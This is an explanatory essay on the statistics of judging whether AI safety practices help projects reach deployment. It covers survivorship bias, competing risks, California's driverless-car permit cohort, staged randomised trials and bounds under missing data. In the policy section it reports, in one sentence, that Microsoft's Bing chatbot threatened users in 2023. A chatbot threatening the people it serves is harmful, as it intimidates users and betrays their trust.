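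Documents can cause a similar problem. Many organisations record safety work on a form that teams complete at a release gate, the meeting that decides whether a system can launch. Projects that stop before the gate have no form, and a careless researcher will count them as unreviewed. If half of the stopped projects never reached the gate, only 120 of the 240 reviews will appear, and the odds ratio will be 4.

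A researcher can easily spot this error by sorting the stopped projects by how long they lasted, because apparent use of the practice will be much higher among those that reached the gate. Missing forms should count as unknown until another source shows whether the project used the practice. The reviewers' own files are a good source, since an outside firm will usually have sent an invoice even if the project was stopped.

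A project can also be in the study twice. A hospital might close "Project Heron" in March, restart it in April as "ScanAssist" with the same staff and deploy it a year later. The ministry's list would then include one stopped project and one deployed project. Suppose 60 of the 160 deployed projects that had the review were restarted this way. If the review is on file only under the new name, the stopped group gains 60 projects without a review, and the odds ratio rises to 1.78. If it's on file under both names, the odds ratio falls to 1.24. Shared staff, suppliers or budget codes will reveal many of these pairs, especially when one project starts soon after another ends.

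### Failed software and failed drugs

Nobody seems to have published a case-control study of whether AI safety practices help projects reach deployment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes even the analysis of AI incidents, for which data are easier to get, as "nascent". But researchers in other fields have compared failures with successes, and their work shows the difficulties an AI study would face.

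Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, started from the 5,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They identified 104 that had failed, mostly by asking the developers of inactive projects, and compared them with the 104 most popular projects and with a random 104 from the same list. Two of the practices they looked at were contributing guidelines, which tell outsiders how to submit changes, and continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each change:

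| Practice | Failed projects | Random projects | Most popular projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributing guidelines | 16% | 32% | 72% |
| Continuous integration | 27% | 45% | 68% |

The odds ratio depends heavily on the comparison group. For contributing guidelines, it is about 13.5 against the most popular projects but only 2.5 against the random ones. The most popular projects are a poor comparison group for the same reason that famous AI products would be.

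The random group came from the whole list, so this part of the study resembles a case-cohort design. Analyzed as one, it suggests that projects with continuous integration were a little under half as likely to fail as projects without it. This estimate is rough because many developers didn't reply, and those who did may differ from the rest.

A bigger weakness is that Coelho and Valente checked which practices each project had in 2016, not which it had adopted before it failed. None of the failed projects had an issue template, a standard form for reporting bugs, compared with 15% of the most popular ones. But GitHub only introduced its issue templates in February 2016, when most of the failed projects were already inactive. Popularity could also lead projects to adopt these practices, instead of the reverse, because a project with hundreds of contributors needs guidelines more than one with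 two. Coelho and Valente acknowledge that association isn't causation, but also write that the practices seem to affect whether projects succeed.

Drug development has better records. Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, used a commercial database to compare 264 biological drugs that reached the market with 1,485 that companies had stopped developing. They didn't need to sample the failures because the database already covered them. They examined whether a company's earlier successes and failures affected its next drug, adjusting for factors such as research spending, the year the project began and how often drugs for similar diseases had failed.

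Experience helped a little. For an otherwise average project, an increase of one standard deviation in a company's past successes lowered the predicted chance of failure from 94% to 89%. The same increase in past late-stage failures lowered it from 95% to 93%, while early failures brought no clear benefit. Like a safety practice, past experience comes before the outcome and differs between companies.

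Garzón-Vico and colleagues also compared drugs within the same company, so that lasting differences between companies wouldn't distort the result. This removes a lot of confounding but also discards a lot of data. The comparison excludes companies whose drugs all failed or all succeeded, and the main analysis could use only 79 of the 904 organisations. An AI study using this method would exclude every start-up with only one project.

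Their source population also leaves out drugs that failed before human trials, because information about those failures is hard to get. It excludes drugs still in development in March 2015 too. If experienced companies drop hopeless drugs sooner, more of their failures will have happened by then and be in the data, and experience will look less useful than it is.

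## Following projects from the start and introducing a practice in stages

Garzón-Vico and colleagues left out drugs still in development because their comparison required the final outcome of each drug. A cohort study can include unfinished projects. The researcher enrols every project at time zero, records whether it uses the safety practice, and follows it until deployment, cancellation or the end of the study. Because projects are not selected by outcome, the researcher can calculate the share deployed in each group, and therefore the risk ratio, and can also record the date of each deployment.

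The drawback is that a researcher who wants to know what happens within two years of funding has to watch for two years, unless an old register or permit list lets them start from past projects.

### Cancelled projects in a survival curve

The usual tool for follow-up data is the Kaplan-Meier curve, which medical researchers use to estimate the share of patients still alive after a given time. For AI projects, "surviving" would mean not being deployed yet. On each date with a deployment, the researcher divides the number of deployments (d) by the number of projects still under observation (n), then multiplies together all the values of 1 − d/n so far to estimate the share not yet deployed. Projects that the researcher loses track of drop out of n, which statisticians call censoring. This doesn't bias the estimate if the lost projects would have reached deployment at about the same rate as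 the rest.

Suppose a researcher follows 100 projects. Companies cancel 50 at month 6, and 25 of the other 50 reach deployment at month 12, so the true share deployed is 25%. If the researcher treats the cancelled projects as censored, the calculation at month 12 includes only the other 50 (n = 50). The estimated share not yet deployed is then 1 − 25/50, so the curve shows 50% deployed, as if half of the cancelled projects would also have deployed.

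Some researchers read such a figure as the probability in an ideal world where the other outcomes don't exist, according to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*. Here that would be the share of projects that would ship if the company never cancelled any, which a manager might like to know. That share is 50% only if the cancelled projects were as promising as the others, and companies tend to cancel the ones that are going badly. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that nobody can test this kind of assumption, because once a patient has died of one cause, nobody can observe when any other event would have happened. Likewise, nobody can observe when a cancelled project would have launched.

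Researchers can correct this by treating cancellation as a competing outcome and using the cumulative incidence function. For each date, they multiply the share of all projects still running just before it (neither deployed nor cancelled) by the fraction of those that deploy on that date. The sum of these products is the share of all projects deployed so far. In the example, half of the projects are still running at month 12 and half of those deploy, so the share deployed is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

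The choice of method matters a lot if the practice itself ends projects. Here is the same example with a second group, which doesn't use the practice and has fewer cancellations:

| | Cancelled at month 6 | Deployed at month 12 | Kaplan-Meier estimate | Cumulative incidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the practice (100 projects) | 50 | 25 of the remaining 50 | 50% | 25% |
| Without the practice (100 projects) | 20 | 40 of the remaining 80 | 50% | 40% |

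The Kaplan-Meier estimates suggest that the practice makes no difference, but projects with it are much less likely to reach deployment (risk ratio about 0.63). It's also worth reporting what happened to the projects that weren't deployed. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* explains that one minus the cumulative incidence isn't the chance of escaping every event. Of the 75 undeployed projects with the practice, 50 are dead and 25 are still running.

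If the researcher can follow every project for the full year, the cumulative incidence is a simple count, 25 out of 100. The cumulative incidence function is needed when some projects join late. Suppose 10 of the 50 uncancelled projects had been running for only nine months when the study ended, and 20 of the other 40 deployed at month 12. A simple count gives 20%, because it treats the 10 late projects as failures. The cumulative incidence is still 25%, which is the share of projects that weren't cancelled (0.5) multiplied by 20/40. It's reasonable to censor the 10 late projects because they were still running when the study ended.

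### Companies that tested driverless cars in California

California's list of companies with permits to test autonomous cars makes a good real cohort, because a company needs a permit long before anyone knows whether it will succeed. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Soriano, 2019) lists all 68 permits that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had issued by September 2019, numbered AVT001 to AVT068, apparently in order of issue. Zoox has number 12, and *This Startup Is the Latest to Enter the Self-Driving Race* (Chew, 2016) reported that it was the 12th company to get a permit. Only 63 of the permits were still active in 2019, so the list includes companies that had already left.

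The state's current lists, from California DMV (2026), show which of the 68 still hold a test permit and which may deploy. Deployment here means offering the technology commercially, outside a testing programme:

| Position in autumn 2026 | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Received a deployment permit (Cruise, Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox) | 5 |
| Hold a test permit but have never had a deployment permit | 16 |
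| No longer listed, and never had a deployment permit | 47 |

About 7% of the companies reached deployment, although each has had at least seven years to do so. Someone who started from the 2026 list would find 20 of the original companies, 4 of which are allowed to deploy, and would estimate the rate at 20%. That person would also miss Cruise, which got its deployment permit and later failed.

The count of 20 involves some judgement. Sixteen of the companies are on the list under roughly their old names. The other four are probable successors or sister companies, such as Woven by Toyota for the Toyota Research Institute. Two of the four, AutoMo and Tensor, are approved for driverless testing in the same areas that the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) listed for Baidu's Apollo unit and AutoX. A researcher who matched companies by name alone would record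 four extra failures.

More companies have received permits since 2019. The four sets of lists, including a copy of the 2021 lists in the forum thread *Has Tesla even applied for a permit to test driverless cars* (2021), name about 85 companies in all. But a company that got a permit and gave it up between two lists would not appear in any of them, so only the first 68 companies form a complete cohort.

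### How the others ended

California publishes when companies leave its autonomous vehicle permit program but rarely why. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports that nine companies had withdrawn within about a year but gives no reasons. Another 20 companies held permits but had done no testing on public roads, so a permit doesn't prove that a project is active.

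Researchers have to find the reasons elsewhere. Argo AI, number 66, closed in October 2022 after its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, stopped funding it. Uber sold its self-driving unit to another permit holder, Aurora, in a deal that closed in January 2021, but the unit's permit was still on the state's list that August. Whether Uber's project ended or continued inside Aurora depends on the definition used, and a sale could reasonably count as a third outcome alongside deployment and cancellation. The Chinese ride-hailing company Didi had left by February 2024. Carter (2024) noted in *Chinese tech startups quietly stop testing driverless cars on Californian roads* that US lawmakers were paying closer attention to Chinese companies in the field at the time, so politics may have had more to do with Didi's exit than safety did.

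Cruise counts as a deployment in 2021 and a withdrawal in 2023. It received its deployment permit on September 30, 2021, the same day as Waymo (California DMV (2021)). In October 2023, the DMV suspended that permit and Cruise's permit for driverless testing, but not its permit to test with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*). The CPUC, the state agency that licenses passenger services, lists Cruise's permits as "suspended" in *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, a label that could mean either a temporary pause or a permanent end.

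Exits can also be temporary. By 2022, Pony.ai had lost both of its test permits, the second because of concerns about three of its 71 safety drivers (The Robot Report). It was back on the 2025 list, but a study that ended in 2022 would have recorded the project as stopped.

The deployment permits cover very different uses. Waymo carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, while Mercedes-Benz may deploy its system only on certain freeways, in daytime, at up to 40 miles per hour. A researcher should decide whether both count as real use before using these permits as the outcome.

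### What the permits reveal about safety practices

The state's records allow almost no comparison of safety practices, because every permit holder has to follow the same rules and there is no group without the required practices. Each permit holder needs $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, a training programme for test drivers, and drivers with a nearly clean record. Companies that test without a driver must also monitor their cars continuously and give the police a plan for dealing with them (Paso Robles Daily News, *DMV authorizes WeRide to test driverless vehicles in San Jose*). In April 2026, the state added rules that require every applicant to have a structured safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and at least 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles (Automotive Fleet).

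Companies do differ in how far they drive and how often a safety driver has to take over, which the state calls a disengagement. But the California DMV cautions in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) that its reports aren't designed for comparing companies, and they leave out simulation and testing in other states. Distance also partly reflects how much money a company has. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) studied disengagements at the four companies that tested most, out of 62 with permits. This sample suited the study because a reliability model needs data from a lot of driving, but three of the four companies later received deployment permits, so they weren't typical of the cohort.

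Comparing companies with and without permission to test without a driver is also misleading, because driverless testing is a stage on the way to a driverless service and only the more advanced companies get that far. Eight of the 68 companies had this permission in May 2021, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Eighth company issued a driverless testing permit in California* (2021). Four of those eight have held a deployment permit at some point, compared with one of the other 60.

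A researcher could add practices from other sources, such as whether a company had published a safety report by a fixed date, but five deployments are too few for that to work well. Suppose half of the 68 companies had a practice that made no difference. By chance, at least four of the five deployed companies would be alike in having or lacking it about 36% of the time, and all five would be alike about 5% of the time. Even if all five were alike, that would be only borderline evidence that the practice made a difference.

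### Careful companies and rich ones

A larger cohort would still have confounders, because careful or rich organisations adopt more safety practices and may also be better at deploying products. Four of the five companies with deployment permits are big carmakers or had a wealthy parent. Argo AI and Uber's unit had wealthy backers too, so money alone was not enough to reach deployment.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured. In the earlier example with 400 projects, large companies deployed 70% of their projects and small ones 30%, and the practice looked useful only because large companies used it more. One way to adjust is to weight each project by 1 divided by the chance that a project from a company of that size would be in its group, with or without the practice. Three-quarters of the large companies' projects used the practice, so each of those 150 counts as 1.33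 projects, and each of the 50 small-company projects with the practice counts as 4. Large and small companies then each contribute 200 weighted projects to the group with the practice, and its deployment rate is 50%. The weighted rate without the practice is also 50%, so the apparent benefit disappears. *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis* combines such weights with cumulative incidence to study the side effects of prostate cancer treatments.

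Weighting can't adjust for a confounder that nobody measured. For example, a good engineering manager may insist on early testing and also be good at finishing projects, but databases don't record how good a manager is.

### Introducing a practice in random order

Randomisation keeps good managers from biasing the comparison, because chance decides which teams get the practice. A company that plans to give a practice to all its teams can still randomise the order in which they get it. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) found only 12 studies or protocols that used it. The design has since become much more common, and *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* covers 85 reports from that region alone.

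Suppose a bank has 40 teams, each of which starts four AI projects every half-year. It wants an outside safety review for all new projects, but its reviewers can take on only ten more teams at a time. It draws lots for the order:

| Teams | Half-year 1 | Half-year 2 | Half-year 3 | Half-year 4 | Half-year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First ten | No review | Review | Review | Review | Review |
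| Second ten | No review | No review | Review | Review | Review |
| Third ten | No review | No review | No review | Review | Review |
| Last ten | No review | No review | No review | No review | Review |

Each project keeps the rule that applied when it got its budget, and the bank tracks the project for two years from that date. The trial therefore takes four and a half years. It covers 800 projects, half of them reviewed.

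The bank can't simply compare reviewed projects with unreviewed ones, because the reviewed projects are later on average. Suppose the review does nothing, but better AI models raise the deployment rate from 30% in the first half-year to 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% in the next four. The unreviewed projects will then average 35% and the reviewed ones 45%. The bank has to adjust for time to avoid crediting the review with this improvement, for example by comparing teams within the same half-year. One of ten completed trials covered in *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* did not adjust for time trends.

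Teams may also change their plans if they know when the review will start. A manager who expects it in July could rush a doubtful project through in June. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* says that participants ideally wouldn't know their date but may need time to prepare. The bank should at least count how many projects each team proposes in each half-year, which would also show whether the review deters proposals.

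### How many projects a trial needs

Suppose the true deployment rate is 30% without the practice and 40% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a simple trial with two equal groups needs about this many projects in each:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

The first bracket comes from the significance level and the 80% chance. The second measures how much the results vary by luck, and the last is the size of the effect. Because the effect is squared, detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,370 projects per group, while detecting a rise to 50% would take about 90.

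Projects from the same team also tend to turn out alike, so 20 projects from one team carry less information than 20 from different teams. If a trial assigns whole teams to one group or the other, the required number of projects is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of projects per team and ρ measures how similar they are. With 20 projects per team and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the trial needs nearly 700 projects per group. A staged trial regains some precision by comparing each team with itself, but loses some by adjusting for time. In the bank's trial, only the middle three half-years include both teams that have started the practice and teams that haven't. That leaves 240 projects on each side for direct comparison, so the bank would probably need more teams.

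Large banks, retailers and health services could run such a trial on their internal projects, perhaps pooled across several organisations. A frontier laboratory couldn't run one on its main models, because at ten versions a year it would need about 70 years to reach 353 in each group, and the last models would have little in common with the first. It could still randomise a practice among its internal tools, though the result might not apply to a frontier model.

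### Is it wrong to make some teams wait?

One could object that a company shouldn't withhold a safety practice from anyone for the sake of research, because the practice exists to prevent harm. Brown and Lilford consider the staged design particularly relevant when people expect an intervention to do more good than harm, because everyone eventually gets it. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since the last ten teams at the bank go without the review for two years.

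*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* takes a stricter view. If measurement is the main reason for the trial and there's little doubt that the intervention works, delaying it is unjustified. If the organisation is introducing it anyway and has to do so in phases, a staged trial is a valid option. The bank meets this second condition because its reviewers can't take on 40 teams at once. Some teams have to wait whether or not anyone studies them, and choosing the order by lot is at least as fair as starting with the teams whose managers complain most.

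Some projects should be exempt from the random order. A system that decides who gets a mortgage can do more damage than one that sorts internal email, so the bank could review all its high-risk projects immediately and randomise the order only for the rest. The results would then apply only to the lower-risk projects. The bank should record harm as well as deployment, and introduce the reviews faster if unreviewed systems turn out to be causing harm.

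### Laws as natural experiments

A law can create a comparison that no company would set up. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer with $510 million probably resembles one with $490 million in most ways, so if their projects later reach deployment at different rates, the law could be the reason.

This method needs many companies near the threshold, but few companies train frontier models, and probably no more than five of them have revenue between $400 million and $600 million. A company just below the threshold might also adopt the required practices early because it expects to cross it. And the law imposes several duties at once, so even a clear result wouldn't show which duty caused it.

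Another possible comparison, between states whose laws took effect at different times, would usually lack an untreated group. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a year before New York's law, but a frontier developer usually sells the same model in every state. Once it has published a safety framework for California, it has the same framework in New York.

Local laws on the use of AI are more promising. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools. Suppose the share of hiring-tool projects that reach use within a year fell from 50% to 46% in New York after the law, and rose from 48% to 52% in Chicago. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a drop of 8 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the two cities would have followed the same trend without the law, which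 a researcher can partly check by comparing their trends over several earlier years.

The researcher also needs a list of started projects in both places, and the place without the rule may not have one. When California issued its first permits for testing self-driving cars, Michigan required no special permit, so it was impossible to know how many self-driving cars were on public roads (Associated Press, 2014).

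## Setting limits on the answer when projects stay hidden

Even when some records are permanently lost, a researcher can work out how high or low the true risk ratio could be. In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, 120 with the practice and 180 without it reached deployment. Suppose now that nobody knows how many of the 700 stopped projects used the practice.

### The widest possible range

Call the unknown number x. Then 120 + x projects used the practice, 880 − x didn't, and

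risk ratio = [120 / (120 + x)] / [180 / (880 − x)]

The true risk ratio could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.9, depending on how many of the 700 stopped projects used the practice. If none did, every project with the practice reached deployment, compared with 20% of the others, and the ratio is 4.9. If all did, 15% of the projects with the practice reached deployment, compared with all of the others, and the ratio is 0.15.

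The economist Charles Manski has worked on such worst-case bounds since the late 1980s. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains that the range for a share is as wide as the proportion of missing data. In the example, 70% of the data is missing, so the share of all projects that used the practice lies between 12% and 82%. A bigger sample wouldn't narrow the range if the same proportion were hidden, such as 7,000 of 10,000 projects.

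According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys in the 1950s but gave them up because they were often very conservative. A range from 0.15 to 4.9 is no help to a manager, but it shows that any narrower answer has to come from better data or an assumption.

The most common assumption is that data are "missing at random", which here means that the hidden projects used the practice as often as the visible ones. Because the hidden projects are the stopped ones, this assumes that the practice is unrelated to deployment. 40% of the deployed projects used it, so the assumption implies that 280 of the 700 stopped ones did too, and the risk ratio is exactly 1. Manski considers the assumption rarely credible unless the data come from an ideal randomised experiment.

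### Tracing 70 projects

Suppose the researcher draws 70 of the 700 stopped projects at random, traces them all and finds that 28 (40%) used the practice. The best estimate is again that 280 of the 700 did, now based on evidence. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 29% and 51%, or roughly 200 to 360 projects. Putting these two limits into the formula gives risk ratios of 1.4 and 0.7.

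*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range. For this example, the report could look like this:

| What the researcher knows or assumes about the 700 | Possible risk ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.15 to 4.9 |
| 28 of the 70 easiest to trace used the practice | 0.19 to 3.8 |
| Between 20% and 60% used the practice | 0.57 to 1.9 |
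| 28 of a random 70 used the practice | About 0.7 to 1.4 |

Tracing helps little unless the projects to trace are chosen at random. If the researcher traces the 70 projects that are easiest to find, it's still possible that all of the other 630 used the practice, or that none did. This is a realistic concern because projects that left an audit report are easier to find.

The same problem arises if the researcher can't trace some of the random sample. Suppose the researcher draws 200 projects but can trace only 100, of which 40 used the practice. The share of the sample that used the practice could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, and the risk ratio anywhere from 0.4 to 1.9, even before allowing for chance. It's therefore better to draw a smaller sample and trace every project in it.

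Ranges from different sources can sometimes be combined. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three doctors put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the chance is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. Two health services could combine their ranges for a safety review in this way if the true risk ratio is the same in both. If the ranges didn't overlap, that assumption would be wrong.

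These limits describe how often projects reached deployment, which may differ from the effect of the practice. Even if the researcher knew that exactly 280 stopped projects had used the practice, she would not know how the 600 projects without it would have fared with it, or how the projects that used it would have fared without it. Without further assumptions, using the practice in every project could lead to anywhere from 46 fewer to 54 more deployments per 100 projects than using it in none.

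### How much bias would explain the result?

A reader who has only a published result can calculate how unequal the recording of projects would have to be to produce that result if the practice did nothing. For a reported odds ratio of 3, the selection factor would have to be 3. If the study included every deployed project, it would have to have been three times as likely to include a stopped project without the practice as one with it, for example 30% against 10%.

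Whether that is plausible depends on the source. An audit firm's case studies could easily be that lopsided. A funding agency that keeps the same kind of file on every project is much less likely to have a gap that large. If the agency has files on at least half of the stopped projects in each group, the gap can't be more than twofold, so the true odds ratio is at least 1.5.

But smaller gaps can combine to explain the result. If deployed projects with the practice were 1.5 times as likely to be included as deployed projects without it, a twofold gap among the stopped projects would be enough. The calculation is also worth repeating for the lower end of the confidence interval. If that is 1.4, a selection factor of 1.4 makes the result compatible with no effect.

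Researchers with access to the data can publish results for many assumptions. Besides testing four scenarios for hidden COVID-19 patients, Bokern and colleagues varied the odds of death outside hospital from 0.05 to 2 in each treatment group and showed the corrected odds ratios on a heat map. Readers can then look up the result for the assumptions they believe.

Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, instead calculate how strong the effects of a hidden factor, such as good management, would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio of 3, the factor would have to multiply the chance of deployment by at least 2.9, both with the practice and without it. Among projects with the practice, it would also have to be 2.9 times as common in the recorded projects as in the unrecorded ones. Among projects without the practice, it would have to be 2.9 times as common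 in the unrecorded projects as in the recorded ones. If one of these four connections is weaker, another has to be stronger.

This approach has been applied to a study of Zika virus and microcephaly, in which babies are born with unusually small heads. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. But its odds ratio was 73.1, and to explain that result, a hidden factor would have needed all four connections to be at least 16.6, which is hard to believe.

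The method assumes that, among projects with the same practice and the same hidden factor, whether a project was deployed is unrelated to whether it was recorded. Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2025), in *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias*, call this assumption strong in many real applications. It will often fail for AI projects because deployment itself gets a project noticed, so the simpler sum with the selection factor is safer here.

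The best-known claims about AI governance don't come with enough data for either method. Databricks doesn't give the number of projects started, so there is no odds ratio to test. SiliconANGLE (2026) also cautions that the data can't be statistically projected to companies in general. Gartner's *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025) doesn't give the percentages behind its ratio.

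Gartner's *45% of Organizations With High AI Maturity Keep AI Projects Operational* (2025) gives a percentage for each group, so the calculation is possible. The odds ratio is about 3.3. But the survey counted leaders instead of projects and compared levels of AI maturity, so the result wouldn't be about a safety practice.

### Weighting and Heckman's model

If the recording probabilities are known, weighting can turn the range into a single estimate. Each recorded project counts as 1 divided by its recording probability, much as Wald counted each plane that returned with two hits as 1/q² planes. The earlier database included 28 stopped projects that used the practice, which was 10% of them, and 168 that did not, which was 40%. Multiplying these counts by 10 and 2.5 gives the true 280 and 420, and the odds ratio falls from 4 to 1.

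This correction requires the right probabilities. If the researcher believes the database contains 20% of the stopped projects that used the practice, but it really contains 10%, the corrected odds ratio is 2. The recorded projects in each group must also resemble the unrecorded ones in everything that matters for the comparison, and every kind of project must have some chance of being recorded. Very small probabilities also make the result unstable. If the chance is 1%, each recorded project counts as 100, so finding one more can change the result a lot.

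The economist James Heckman developed a different correction in the 1970s, for cases where unmeasured differences affect who drops out. It suits outcomes that exist only for deployed systems, such as incidents per million uses. The analyst first uses data on all started projects to predict which ones reach deployment, based on traits such as size and sector. The analyst then models the outcome among the deployed systems, adding a term called the inverse Mills ratio, which is larger for systems with a lower predicted chance of deployment. It is about 0.3 for a system with an 84% chance and 1.5 for one with a 16% chance. A system deployed despite a low predicted chance probably had some unmeasured advantage, which the term is meant to account for.

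Heckman's standard model assumes that the unmeasured influences on deployment and on the outcome together follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. In practice, it also needs a variable that affects deployment but not the outcome, such as a budget freeze that ended good and bad projects alike. The model can't correct for the bias in a dataset that contains only deployed projects, because its first step estimates the chance of deployment using the traits of stopped projects as well.

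### A test on mutual funds

Corrections like these are hard to check because data on the missing cases is usually unavailable. Mutual funds are an exception. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, collected data on 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995. The data included 725 funds that had disappeared by the end, mostly through mergers or liquidation, so they could compare the survivors with the full set.

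Leaving out funds that had closed raised the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.37 points in five-year samples, 0.66 in ten-year samples and about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. The bias grew with sample length because funds tend to close after several bad years rather than one. A return from the last year of a sample can have affected only one decision about closing the fund, while an earlier return can have affected several. If one bad year were enough to close a fund, the bias would be the same for any length of sample.

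AI companies may also survive one bad year more easily than three. If so, a ten-year history of today's AI vendors will overstate their performance more than a one-year history will.

Survivorship also distorted the relation between a fund's fees and its returns. The numbers below show how many percentage points of annual return went with one extra point of fees:

| Analysis | All funds | Funds that survived five more years | Survivors, with Heckman's correction |
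| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fees alone | −1.14 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Fees and four other traits | −1.15 | −0.44 | −0.71 |

In the full data, investors lost roughly what they paid in fees. In the analysis of surviving funds that included the other traits, this loss seemed less than half as large, because expensive funds with poor returns had closed. A burdensome safety practice could look easy to adopt for the same reason, if the projects that couldn't bear the burden are missing.

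Heckman's correction removed a bit over a third of the error in the second analysis but made the first one worse. For fund size, studied alone, it turned an estimate close to zero into a clearly negative one, though the full data gave a slightly positive one. Carhart and colleagues blame the omission of past returns, which predict both survival and later returns. The correction's extra term usually had the opposite sign from the one theory predicts, which was a warning that something was wrong. But without data on the dead funds, nobody could have measured how far off the corrected estimates were.

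Theory alone didn't settle the direction of the bias either. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown and colleagues, 1992) showed that survivorship can make past returns seem to predict future ones even if they don't. In the fund data, leaving out closed funds made past returns look less predictive than they were. The direction of the bias depends on how funds close. The 1992 result applies to funds that differ in risk and close after one bad year. When funds close only after several bad years, those that lost twice disappear, while those that lost and then recovered stay in the data.

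### Acting on a wide range

A funder may have to decide on a practice before anyone has narrowed the range. Suppose the random sample of 70 is the only evidence, and the practice causes any difference in deployment rates. At one end of the range, 37.5% of projects reach deployment with the practice and 26.5% without it. At the other end, the rates are 25% with it and 34.6% without it. Over the next 100 projects, the practice could therefore lead to anywhere from about 10 fewer deployments to 11 more.

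Manski discusses two rules for such choices. The maximin rule picks the option with the better worst case. Here that means skipping the practice, since the worst-case deployment rate is 26.5% without it and 25% with it. The minimax-regret rule picks the option with the smaller possible loss relative to the other. Adopting the practice could lose about 10 deployments and skipping it 11, so this rule narrowly favours adopting it. Because the margin is so thin, the choice should depend on the price of the practice and the harm it prevents.

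The funder can also split the projects. If 53 of the 100 use the practice, the funder can lose at most about 5 deployments. Choosing the 53 at random creates a small trial, and its results will narrow the range for the next decision.

Or the funder can pay for more tracing first. If a random 280 of the stopped projects were traced instead of 70, and the share that had used the practice was still 40%, the range would shrink to about 0.9 to 1.1. At 20 hours per project, tracing the additional 210 would take 4,200 hours. This could be worthwhile for a rule that will cover thousands of projects, but probably not for a single department's budget.

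### How much evidence a rule needs

People disagree about how much evidence governments should wait for before regulating AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are new, hard to measure or known mainly to companies. It notes that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

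*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) makes a similar case for general readers but notes that the tobacco comparison is limited because some leaders of AI companies openly stress the dangers of their own technology.

The opposing argument is that a rule brings certain burdens for benefits that may not exist, and that a bad rule is hard to repeal. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado wants new rules only once people understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before any "highly committal" policy.

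Casper and colleagues reply by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules limit how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, which cost less and produce the missing evidence. Their position may therefore be close to that of Bommasani and his co-authors, who also called for a registry and incident reporting but didn't specify a role for regulators.

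This distinction seems right for a project register, which takes a few hours per project and would reveal the stopped ones. It is less clear for audits. A required audit that ends in a report is a process rule, but an audit that can block a release also limits what a company may do. Casper and colleagues respond to worries about cost by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most burdensome steps, such as risk assessments. That doesn't address the burden on a start-up with three employees. The more burdensome a practice is and the harder it is to undo, the better the evidence for requiring it should be.

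That evidence can be about the harm prevented instead of deployment. Suppose reviewing 100 hospital projects costs £2 million and the resulting delays cost another £3 million. If the reviews prevent one failure that would have done £8 million of harm, they are worth requiring even though they slow deployment. The wide range for the risk ratio matters here only because it makes the cost of delay uncertain.

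If a practice helps projects reach deployment, companies already have a reason to adopt it, so the case for requiring it is weaker unless they don't know about the benefit. The case for a requirement is strongest when a practice slows a company down but protects people outside it. A practice can also help deployment without making anything safer. For example, a certificate that reassures buyers but finds no faults would get more systems into use, including dangerous ones.
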